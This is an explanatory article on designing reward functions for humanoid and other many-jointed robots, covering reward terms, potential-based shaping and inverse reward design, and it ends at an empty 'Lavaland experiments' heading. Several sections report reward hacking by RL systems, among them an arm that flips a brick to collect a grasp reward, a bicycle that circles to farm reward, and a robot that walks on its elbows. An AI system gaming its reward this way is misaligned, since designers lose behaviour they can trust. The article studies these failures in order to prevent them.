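# Reward functions for robots with many joints: specified by the designer or learned by the robot

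## What a reward function does in a robot with many joints

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action of a robot. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the robot tries out movements, receives these numbers, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase their total. Engineers use this method for movements that are hard to program directly, such as walking on two legs or turning an object in a hand with several fingers. According to Kober, Bagnell and Peters's survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, the method is attractive because the designer only has to score how well each step went, without specifying the movement itself.

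A robot trained on a badly chosen reward function learns the wrong behaviour as thoroughly as it would have learned the right one. A designer can write the reward function, a program can search for it, or the robot can learn it from people or compute it from its own experience. These methods differ in how much they depend on the designer's beliefs about the robot and the places where it will work.

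### One robot crossing a room

One task for a humanoid robot is to walk across a room at one metre per second. The Unitree G1, which Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, can do this. It weighs about 33 kilograms and has 29 motorised joints.

The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, in principle including everything that affects what happens next. The robot senses only part of it. Fifty times a second, the G1's controller reads 96 numbers: three for how fast the body is turning, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, three for the velocity command, 58 for the angle and speed of every joint, and 29 for the controller's last action. None of these comes from a camera, so the instruction to cross the room has to reach the controller as a velocity command, in this case one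 metre per second straight ahead.

An *action* is what the robot does next. Here it is a set of 29 target angles, one per joint, which the motor controllers convert into torques. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into an action. In the G1, it is a neural network that takes in the last five sets of readings. Before training, its output is close to random and the robot falls over. Choi and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated robots side by side for a total of 368.6 million steps, or about 85 days of simulated time.

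After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. Training does not seek the highest reward at the next step, though. It seeks a high *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Choi and colleagues set it to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60 percent of its weight, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 percent. A reward at the far wall of a ten-metre room therefore hardly affects the robot's first steps. Kober and colleagues warn that a low discount factor produces short-sighted policies and can even make a controller unstable, and they consider discounting often inadmissible in robot control. The G1 nevertheless walks with discounted rewards. The designer chooses γ before the robot moves, and that choice changes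 which behaviour scores best.

The *value function* gives the return that the robot can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. A second network, the critic, estimates it during training. After each step the learning program compares what the critic expected with what happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the old state, V(s′) is the value of the new one, and r is the reward in between. Suppose the robot pitches forward past the point of recovery. The reward at that step may be high, since a falling robot moves forward quickly. But the value of the new state is low, because such states have led to falls during training. So δ is negative, and training makes the preceding action less likely. This is how a robot can learn to avoid a fall before it happens. However, the critic's estimates are learned from the rewards alone, so any mistake in the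 reward function carries over to the value function.

### Too many postures to score

A robot with many joints has too many postures for a designer to mark each one good or bad. If each joint had only three positions (bent, halfway and straight), a robot with 29 joints would have 3²⁹ postures, or about 7 × 10¹³. Marking one posture per second would take more than two million years. *GaitSpan* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk and run, includes a robot with 22 joints. With three positions per joint, marking its postures at the same rate would still take about a thousand years.

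Three positions is also very coarse, and posture is only part of the state. Kober and colleagues note that dividing each of n sensed quantities into ten levels gives 10ⁿ states, which is 10⁹⁶ for the G1's 96 numbers. In practice, "high-dimensional" means that many quantities can vary at once, which makes the problem difficult because each added quantity multiplies the number of possible states.

What a designer can write is a formula over a few chosen quantities. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) has a compact one for a humanoid's legs, with four terms:

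- 1.2 × a score for moving at the commanded velocity
- 1.1 × a score for turning at the commanded rate
- −0.000004 × the sum of the squared joint torques
- −0.6 × the squared speed at which the body rocks forwards, backwards and sideways

The two scores follow a bell curve, equalling 1 for a perfect match and falling towards 0 as the error grows. Choi and colleagues use the same shape. With their settings and a command of one metre per second, a robot moving at 0.9 metres per second scores 0.96, one moving at 0.5 scores 0.37, and one standing still scores 0.02. Their full baseline reward has fourteen terms, eleven of which are penalties.

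A formula like this assigns a number to each of the 10⁹⁶ situations, including those nobody has thought about. It also gives the same number to any two situations that differ only in something it leaves out. The four-term reward leaves out where the feet land, so a long stride and a short shuffle score the same if their speed, torque and rocking are the same.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The four-term formula is a *dense* reward, which means it scores better behavior higher than worse behavior at every step. A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere. *RDA* (2026), which tests a language-model program that writes reward functions, uses the simplest sparse reward as a baseline, giving 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The humanoid in the room would receive 1 when it reached the far wall and 0 until then.

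The sparse version is easy to write and leaves little room for misunderstanding, but a robot that never reaches the wall gets the same return from every attempt. Kober and colleagues point out that a robot can't learn from equal returns, because they don't show which policy is closer to a good one. Their example is a table tennis robot that is rewarded only for winning a match and might not win one in its lifetime. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a small maze where only the bottom-right square carries a reward. The learner got stuck repeating the same moves. Adding random noise to the rewards made it try more varied moves, although the noise held no information about the maze.

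Yet sparse rewards are common. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent works in robot learning that use only sparse rewards. This fits with the point about differences, because a robot that already succeeds now and then, perhaps after starting from a partly trained policy, gets returns of both 0 and 1 to compare. A humanoid that starts from random movements and has to cross ten metres gets only returns of 0.

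Dense rewards speed up learning but require extra assumptions. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks that *RDA* also uses, breaks each task into parts such as keeping balance and getting close to the goal. Each part is a guess, possibly wrong, about how a robot gets the task done. Kober and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to keep a ball bouncing on a racket. If the reward depends on how near the ball comes to a desired height, many of the solutions that training can settle on simply lift the racket with the ball resting on it. Scoring high on the written reward without the intended behaviour is usually called reward hacking. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, considers the problem particularly acute in high-dimensional settings, where hand-written rewards are hard to specify and check.

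### Who places the reward

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the reward arriving from the environment, next to the new state. A. Harry Klopf, whose work from the 1970s and 1980s connected these methods with theories of animal learning, objected to this. Woergoetter and Porr take up his argument in their encyclopedia article *Reinforcement learning*. An animal's sensors receive sensations, such as pressure, temperature or a pattern of light, and none of these is labelled "good" or "bad". Any evaluation has to happen inside the animal or come from a teacher.

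When the G1 robot walks, a force of 300 newtons on its foot is normal, but the same force on its knee probably means a fall. The force reading alone can't distinguish the two. Choi and colleagues wrote the distinction into their reward as a single term, which subtracts 1 for every body part other than the ankles that touches something with more than one newton of force.

Whether the environment evaluates a robot's behavior depends largely on how one defines the environment, as Woergoetter and Porr concede. If it means everything outside the policy, it includes the program that computes the reward, so the environment does evaluate. Even under this definition, the evaluation still depends on a designer, because a person wrote that program.

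Woergoetter and Porr call the resulting task, deciding where the rewards and punishments go, the *credit structuring problem*. It is easy to confuse with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward already received. The learning algorithm handles credit assignment with the help of the value function, but only after someone has dealt with credit structuring. They distinguish three arrangements.

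With *external evaluative feedback*, the designer sets rewards and punishments by hand. Woergoetter and Porr think this works only in very limited scenarios, because it requires detailed knowledge of the robot's world. Florentin Wörgötter, the same author, argues this at more length in *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control*. Continuous movement has infinitely many state-action pairs, and the designer must decide in advance how to assign rewards to them. A wrong choice can slow or stop learning, or produce unwanted behaviour.

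With *internal evaluative feedback*, the robot has sensors for physical conditions, and the designer decides only which conditions count as rewarding. In the encyclopedia's example, a battery-powered robot is rewarded for finding its charging station and punished for hitting a wall. This is more general because the robot can find charging stations the designer didn't know about. But Wörgötter thinks it may be just as dangerous. An animal finds food rewarding only if it is hungry, and perhaps not if it is frightened or exhausted. An outside observer cannot see these conditions. A designer who permanently fixes what is good for the robot repeats the earlier mistake at a higher level. To avoid it, he writes, the designer would have to "see the world with the system's eyes", which people cannot do even with one another.

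The remaining type is *non-evaluative feedback*, in which no signal counts as good or bad. The robot learns only which signals come before others, so that it can start a built-in reflex earlier. Wörgötter regards this as the only way to achieve real autonomy, though someone still has to build in the reflex.

Wörgötter also wrote that reinforcement learning was not very successful in continuous control, the kind that robots need, but that has since changed. Choi and colleagues put their policies on a physical G1 and measured 258 metres of steady walking. The policies were trained with a great deal of simulation and a short, hand-written reward formula, and some also used a reward learned from recordings of people walking. Wörgötter and Porr's other claim has held up better. They expect substantial problems where "the world-model of the designer does not match" the robot's own. Success on a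 flat floor does not count against that, because the formula works there only because its designers know a lot about flat floors and walking.

One problem is *dependence*, which means that a reward leads to the intended behaviour only where the designer's beliefs about the robot's body, its surroundings and its future situations are right. The G1's contact penalty suits an empty floor, but on a staircase the penalty for a hand on the railing would be as large at every step as the reward for perfect speed.

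*Interference* means that the designer's evaluation conflicts with another part of the reward, the robot's internal state, or its learning. A penalty on effort can conflict with the reward for speed and make the robot walk badly, and a reward for speed can keep a robot moving when its battery is nearly empty.

A designer who writes the formula by hand has to look for both. Other methods relieve the designer of part of this work. A program can generate candidate formulas and keep those that work well in training; Woergoetter and Porr already mention reward functions that evolve over generations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as a person's demonstration. Preference learning fits one to judgements of which of two behaviours is better. With intrinsic motivation, the robot computes a reward from its own experience, for instance from how fast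 its predictions improve, and some robots also set their own goals. People still choose the program's measure of success, who demonstrates or judges, and what kind of experience earns a reward.

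## Writing a reward function by hand

Designers commonly write the reward for a walking robot as a weighted sum of *reward terms*, like the four-term formula above. Each term's weight sets how much it counts. A first version is quick to write. But engineers then spend substantial time tuning it, as Jeon, Heim and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023).

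### From a task to a formula

The designer first states in words that the humanoid should walk at the commanded velocity, in any direction, without falling. The designer then picks quantities that show whether it is doing so. In simulation there are many to choose from, including the exact velocity of the body and the exact force under each foot. A physical robot may have no sensor for either, but it doesn't need one to compute rewards, because rewards are used only during training.

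The designer writes the *task terms*, which score how well the robot follows its commands, then adds penalties on things like torque, jerky movement and collisions, as well as *style terms*, which favour one way of walking over others that reach the same speed. The designer gives every term a weight, trains a policy, watches the robot move, changes the formula and trains again.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed. Half had designed it for a robotics task, and 22 of the 24 had refined it by trial and error. For the first version, 15 had started from a function that somebody else had written and 15 had used intuition about how the learner would learn; some had done both. A reward function can therefore contain earlier designers' beliefs about a robot that its current designer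 has never worked with.

Eighteen of the 24 practitioners judged the result by watching the trained behaviour, and 15 by plotting some measure of performance. Seven had seen the learner exploit a loophole in the reward function and changed the function to close it. More often, the behaviour stopped improving while it was still unsatisfactory, which led 13 practitioners to change the reward.

Software has made each round of tuning faster. In *mjlab*, Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a training program in which the designer adds each reward term separately. The program computes the weighted sum and records each term's total for every attempt, so the designer can see which terms dominate. The designer can then change a weight with a single command-line option.

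### Twenty-one terms for one humanoid

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design*, list the full reward for their robot, Duke Humanoid V2. It is 1.2 metres tall, weighs 36 kilograms and has 31 motorised joints, four of which aim its two cameras. They trained it with the software by Zakka and colleagues, running 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 15,000 rounds of training. The reward has 21 terms in four groups:

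| Group | Terms, with weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task tracking | walking velocity 2.0; turning rate 2.5; accumulated velocity error 1.0; arm pose 2.0; gaze 1.0 | Follow the commands for legs, arms and cameras |
| Posture and balance | upright body 1.0; joints near a default posture 1.0; feet flat 0.2 | Stay in a stable position |
| Gait shaping | time each foot spends in the air 0.2; unequal air time −1.0; height of a moving foot −1.0; height of each swing −0.25; slipping −0.2; hard landings −0.5 | Take proper steps |
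| Regularisation and energy | change of action −0.5; arm action −0.01, growing to −0.5; rocking −0.05; joint limits −1.0; self-collision −1.0; torque −0.002; power −0.0004 | Move smoothly and cheaply, and protect the hardware |

The task terms contribute up to 8.5 of the roughly 11 points available from all the positive terms. One of them, the accumulated velocity error, deals with a robot that is always slightly slow. Such a robot loses little on the velocity term, but at 0.8 metres per second instead of 1.0, it falls 20 centimetres further behind every second.

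The gait-shaping terms discourage the shuffling that the four-term formula allows. Two of the six terms compare the foot's height with a target the designer chose, and a good target depends on the ground. *FORGE* (2026), another humanoid study, splits this group in two, with one set of terms for when each foot should touch the ground and another for the shape of the step. It also rewards the robot for following a planned swing with its hands. The hands have almost no effect on balance in its simplified model of the robot, but the swing gives the next stage of training a more human-like motion to copy.

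The velocity term is again a bell curve. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking robots of many different shapes with a 23-term reward, uses the same term with a weight of 2 and a squared width of 0.25. For a command of 1.0 metres per second and an actual speed of 0.8, it gives

2 · exp(−(1.0 − 0.8)² / 0.25) = 2 · exp(−0.16) ≈ 1.70

A perfect match would give 2, so the robot loses 0.30 by being 20 percent too slow. The software by Zakka and colleagues multiplies every term by the length of a control step. At fifty steps a second, the robot would receive 0.034 per step, or 1.70 per second.

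The width matters as much as the weight. With a squared width of 0.05, the same robot would score 0.90, giving it a stronger incentive to be accurate. But a robot that was standing still or had just begun to creep forward would score practically zero, so the reward would give almost no guidance early in training. With a squared width of 1, standing still would already score 0.74, and the last 0.2 metres per second would add only 0.08.

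The weights in the table are hard to compare because the terms have different units. The torque term can produce a large penalty even though its weight is only −0.002, compared with −1.0 for joint limits, because it squares whatever exceeds half of a joint's maximum torque. The knee motors can produce 120 newton-metres. A knee motor reduces the reward by 0.8 at 80 newton-metres and by 7.2 at 120, almost as much as all the task terms can add. A motor that tilts the ankle sideways has a maximum of 36 newton-metres and reduces the reward by only 0.65 at full torque.

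Large penalties can also make it better for the robot to fall. If they outweigh the positive terms at every step, each further step lowers the return, so a robot that falls at once gets a higher return than one that keeps trying. *Shape Your Body* avoids this by setting negative totals to zero before adding a small reward for staying upright.

### Fewer than ten terms

Rewards for humanoids often have more than twenty terms, and Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, argue that this makes them hard to tune and the training brittle. They added a term only if they found it necessary, and ended up with fewer than ten:

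- rewards for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate
- a term that guides the height of the swinging foot
- a penalty for straying from the default pose
- penalties for crossing the feet or turning them out of parallel
- a reward for every step without a fall
- penalties for a tilted torso and for abrupt changes of action

Seo and colleagues used this reward to train walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The simulated robots walked on flat and rough ground while the program varied their mass and friction, delayed their actions and pushed them every few seconds. The policies then worked on the physical robots. For copying whole-body human movements, the researchers reused a similarly short reward from earlier work and trained with 16,384 simulated robots on four larger graphics processors.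 The physical G1 then performed a dance of more than two minutes.

The experiments show that a short reward can be enough for robust walking. The 15 minutes aren't evidence for short rewards by themselves, because the experiments varied the algorithm and its settings but didn't compare a short reward with a long one. Seo and colleagues used FastSAC and FastTD3, two learning algorithms that reuse old experience. PPO, the usual algorithm for such robots, learned more slowly with the same reward terms and struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds.

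Some of the designer's knowledge also moved out of the reward and into other parts of the training, so counting reward terms understates how much the designer has decided. The program ends an attempt when anything except a foot touches the ground, whereas Choi and colleagues penalise such contact. It uses mirrored copies of the training data to encourage a symmetrical walk, while Xia and colleagues penalise unequal steps. It also increases the penalties gradually as the robot learns to stay up for longer.

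Designers can test a larger share of the possible weight combinations when a reward is short. Testing every combination of three values for nine weights takes 19,683 training runs, or about 205 days at 15 minutes each. For 21 weights, it would take about 300,000 years. No designer runs such a search, and most combinations in a long reward remain untried.

Some common reward terms may also be redundant. When a system has to come to rest at a target, designers usually penalise both its distance from the target and its speed. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) found that policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, solved a variety of these tasks without the speed penalty. This makes sense because training maximises the sum of rewards over time, and a system that is still moving will soon leave the target and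 lose reward for its distance.

Other terms are necessary even though they look redundant. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a robot to roll a person over, for use with injured people. The study removed each term in turn, retrained the robot, and tested it 100 times on each of five body models. Without the force penalty, the robot scored higher but used far more force. Without the smoothness penalty, the safety figures stayed about the same, but the robot completed the task less often and could change its force instantaneously, which would injure a patient.

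Designers can better judge how many terms a reward function needs by removing them one at a time than by aiming for an ideal number. The Duke robot needs more terms partly because it has more to do. Three of its 21 terms concern only its arms and cameras.

### Guidance that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

A reward term meant to speed up learning can change what the robot learns. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

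Researchers call this kind of added guidance *reward shaping*. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions scores −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to a position nearer the goal, a move forward scores 2 and a move back still scores −1. The bicycle then gains a point every time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever.

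Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and γ is 1. A move forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal gains 9 points, so the direct route, which now scores 106 instead of 97, remains the best.

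The same thing happens with discounting. Over a whole attempt, the added rewards sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1, the first part shrinks towards zero as the attempt goes on, while the second depends only on where the robot started. The return of every policy from that starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (If attempts can end, the potential at the end has to be zero, or without discounting any fixed number.)

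Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, because the robot could then find the best action by comparing immediate rewards alone. Designers don't have that function, but they can estimate it. In one of the test problems, a learner crosses a grid on which each move succeeds 80 percent of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 roughly estimates the moves still needed, and the potential is minus that number. Such an estimate depends on the designer's model of the world, as a penalty does, but a wrong potential can only slow learning and can't change which behaviour scores best.

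This guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may never find. Jeon and colleagues therefore tested potentials on the MIT Humanoid, a simulated running robot with ten moving leg joints. They started with a basic reward of eight terms and added three more, for an upright body, a certain body height, and straight, symmetrical legs. In one version, the three added terms rewarded the robot at every step for its current posture. In the other, they were potentials and rewarded it for improving its posture. They trained the robot ten times with each version and ten times with the basic reward alone.

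The potentials made learning only slightly faster. Their main benefit was making the results much less sensitive to the weights, which makes tuning easier. In the ordinary version, the robot quickly maximised the posture terms, apparently at the expense of the basic reward. It scored slightly worse on the basic reward than a robot trained without the posture terms.

With the basic reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, which seemed to hurt its turning at high speed. Both sets of additional terms fixed this. That is surprising for the potentials, which shouldn't change the best policy. Perhaps running with inward-turned legs was never the best policy under the basic reward, and the robot learned it only because it gives sideways stability early in training.

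The potentials may also have changed the best policy slightly. Jeon and colleagues found that the γ in the formula could make training unstable. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stays perfectly upright at a potential of 1 receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, which penalizes it for good posture. They replaced this γ with 1 but kept discounting in the rest of the training. The potential terms then no longer cancel completely, and the remainder is equivalent to an ordinary posture reward at one hundredth of the weight. This is small, but enough to break the strict guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

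### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A designer who tunes a reward function by trial and error fits it to the learning program as well as to the task. Booth and colleagues studied this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

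They trained learners with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the learners spent not hungry. The ranking changed substantially with the learning settings, so how well a function worked depended partly on those settings. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 functions written by people, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one function, one algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a possible million, while another averaged 107.

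The 107 functions came from a user study in which 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Twenty-five of them submitted a function that was correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 of these were also correct when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 percent) had written a reward function whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts.

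The most common cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the 0.3 rewards add up. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Nearly all participants (97 percent) added guidance to their reward functions, although the available algorithms could learn the task without it.

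Booth and colleagues also checked whether the participants had fitted their rewards to their own algorithms. They looked at the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better, with at least one of three standard algorithms, than the one they submitted.

A grid with four numbers is much simpler than a humanoid. A reward with 21 weights leaves more room for fitting to a particular algorithm, but the results with short rewards are encouraging because Seo and colleagues used nearly the same terms for two robots and three algorithms. Their comparison with PPO is still open to objection, since a reward tuned with one algorithm can make another look worse than it is.

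Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the real task and one that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then change the second freely and judge every result by the first. Jeon and colleagues did something similar when they compared all their robots on the basic reward alone. Xia and colleagues went further and left the reward out of their final test, which measured whether the robot grasped two objects, how long it took and how much energy it used.

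## Finding what the reward assumes about the world

Tuning shows that a reward works for one robot in one set of surroundings. It doesn't show which of the designer's beliefs the result depends on. A designer can look for those beliefs by asking five questions about every reward term:

- Which things exist? A penalty for touching anything but the floor makes sense only if the room contains nothing the robot should touch.
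- Which measurement stands for the goal? A designer who wants a robot to cross a room may score its forward speed instead.
- What do the sensors report? A physical robot can only estimate how fast its body is moving.
- What can the body do? A reward for speed doesn't require the robot to move by taking steps.
- Which situations will arise? A target height for the swinging foot suits some kinds of ground better than others.

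### A failure for each question

The best-known failure came from a faulty measurement. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so they added rewards for partial success. At each step the arm received 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for grasping it, or 1 for a finished stack. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which Popov and colleagues thought was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But at one stage the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it.

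Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the point was on the brick's underside, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. The article gives the impression that the reward grew with height, but Krakovna corrected this in a comment on it, writing that the arm received a fixed amount once the underside passed 3 centimetres. Placing the brick upside down on the other one would therefore have earned no more than flipping it on the table, which was easier.

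Stacking probably still scored best, but the arm found the flip first. Keeping the brick flipped for all 150 steps of an attempt would earn at most 37.5 from the grasping reward, while a policy that stacks reliably earns more than 100. The designer could rule out the flip by also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a condition is easy to miss.

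In *CriticHack* (2026), the failure concerns which objects are present. Its drawer task includes a distractor, a second object that the robot can open by mistake. The robots learned from Robometer, a trained model that scores behaviour by how it looks, rather than from a hand-written formula. In all five training runs, the robots succeeded more often but also failed more often by opening the wrong object. Five runs that used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward raised success at least as much without increasing these failures. Designers who use a learned reward therefore still need to ask which other objects might be present.

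Sensors matter most when a physical robot computes its own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a NAO, a small humanoid, to dribble a ball into a goal. The reward depended on the robot's estimate of the ball's position, and the robot could lose sight of the ball while approaching it. To keep bad estimates from counting as progress, they rewarded progress only while the robot could see the ball, and subtracted up to 0.5 per step while it couldn't. The bonus of 10 for a goal still relied on the estimated position, so the robot could receive it without scoring. They counted the real goals separately and found nine in 7,000 steps of training.

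*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes a case where researchers were wrong about what a robot's body could do. They wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking with a broken leg, so they had a program search in simulation for gaits that used the legs in different proportions. One task was to walk fast without any foot touching the ground, which seemed impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

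A simulated humanoid found a similar solution when its designers let it keep moving after a fall. Walking tasks usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff while searching for varied gaits, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet. The cutoff had saved computing time and made learning easier, but it had also prevented the robot from finding this way of moving.

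These two examples show how poorly people predict what a body can do, although the robots did no harm and their designers were looking for unusual movements. A checklist helps only with assumptions the designer can put into words, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that many wrong assumptions are details that "simply never occurred to the designer". They expect correct specification to become more important as learning algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an odd solution that a weaker one would miss.

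### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* is a method for dealing with things the designer overlooked. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains it with the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that works well there. Later the robot comes to a place with lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so the robot takes the shortest route, straight through it.

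Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it, which is the normal approach. The robot interprets that evidence in light of the settings the designer considered. If she considered only a map without lava, a reward that ignores lava produces the same behaviour there as one that penalises it, so her writing a reward that ignores lava is no evidence that she wouldn't mind it.

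To turn this into a formula, the method describes each route by its *features*, such as how many squares of grass, dirt and lava it crosses. The reward for a route is the weighted sum wᵀφ, where φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. Alice writes the weights w̃ for a training map M̃, but her true weights are w*. A robot that follows w̃ on her map produces routes with average features φ̃. The central assumption is that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on her map, judged by her true weights:

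P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. If it is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she almost always chooses one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability that some weights w are the true ones, given what she wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of those weights before the robot takes the written reward into account. Z(w) is the *normalising constant*, the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written.

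Alice's map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whichever reward she writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w), and has no effect on either. If "harmless" and "harmful" were equally likely under the prior, they stay equally likely. But her reward led to routes that mostly avoid grass, which makes weights that penalise grass more probable.

The normalising constant Z(w) corrects for weights that give every route a high score. If some weights added five points to every route, the exponential would be larger, but those weights wouldn't explain Alice's choice any better. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the five points.

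Computing this constant takes most of the computation, because the program has to work out what a robot would do on Alice's map for each reward she could have written. With three weights and ten possible values for each, that means solving 1,000 planning problems. For a humanoid, each problem might require a full training run.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried two approximations. One uses a limited random sample of rewards. The other sums over possible routes instead of possible rewards, which amounts to inferring Alice's weights as if she had demonstrated the behaviour β times.

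### Choosing a route when the reward is uncertain

Suppose the short route to the target crosses lava. It is worth 10 if lava is harmless and −90 if lava is harmful, and the robot considers both equally likely. A detour is worth 8 either way. The expected values are:

- short route: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40
- detour: 8

The robot takes the detour, which loses it only 2 points if the lava turns out to be harmless. It would do so whenever the probability of harm was above 2 percent.

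Averages are not always this cautious. Suppose the unknown terrain could be either dangerous or full of gold, so that the short route is worth −10 or 30 with equal probability. Its average is 10, and a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to avoid such gambles. Their *risk-averse planner* draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the route ξ whose worst value is highest:

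ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The short route's worst value is now −10, so the robot takes the detour and misses any gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think the robot should eventually use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

Their planner worked much better when it took the worst case separately at each step rather than once for the whole route. A single set of sampled weights then has to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain, not to all of them at once.

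The planner also needs a reference point, because adding the same amounts to the features of every route can change which route has the best worst case, though not which has the best average. If an option's features are all zero, it is worth 0 under all weights, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under all of them. The best results came from setting the average behaviour on the training map to zero, so that an uncertain robot tries to behave much as it would have there.

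*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) applies the worst case to the robot's loss, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The paper considers all the rewards that fit the evidence, without giving them probabilities. In the lava example, the robot could lose 98 points on the short route and at most 2 on the detour, so it still takes the detour. But in the example with gold, it could lose 22 points on the detour and only 18 on the short route. A robot that has to commit to one route would take the short one. This seems more sensible than always avoiding the unknown, because it also counts the loss from missing something good.

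The smallest worst-case loss the robot can achieve also shows how uninformative the evidence is for the task. When the robot can choose only between these two routes, this loss is 2 points in the lava example and 18 in the gold example. If the loss is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence or accepting a weaker guarantee.

### The Lavaland experiments

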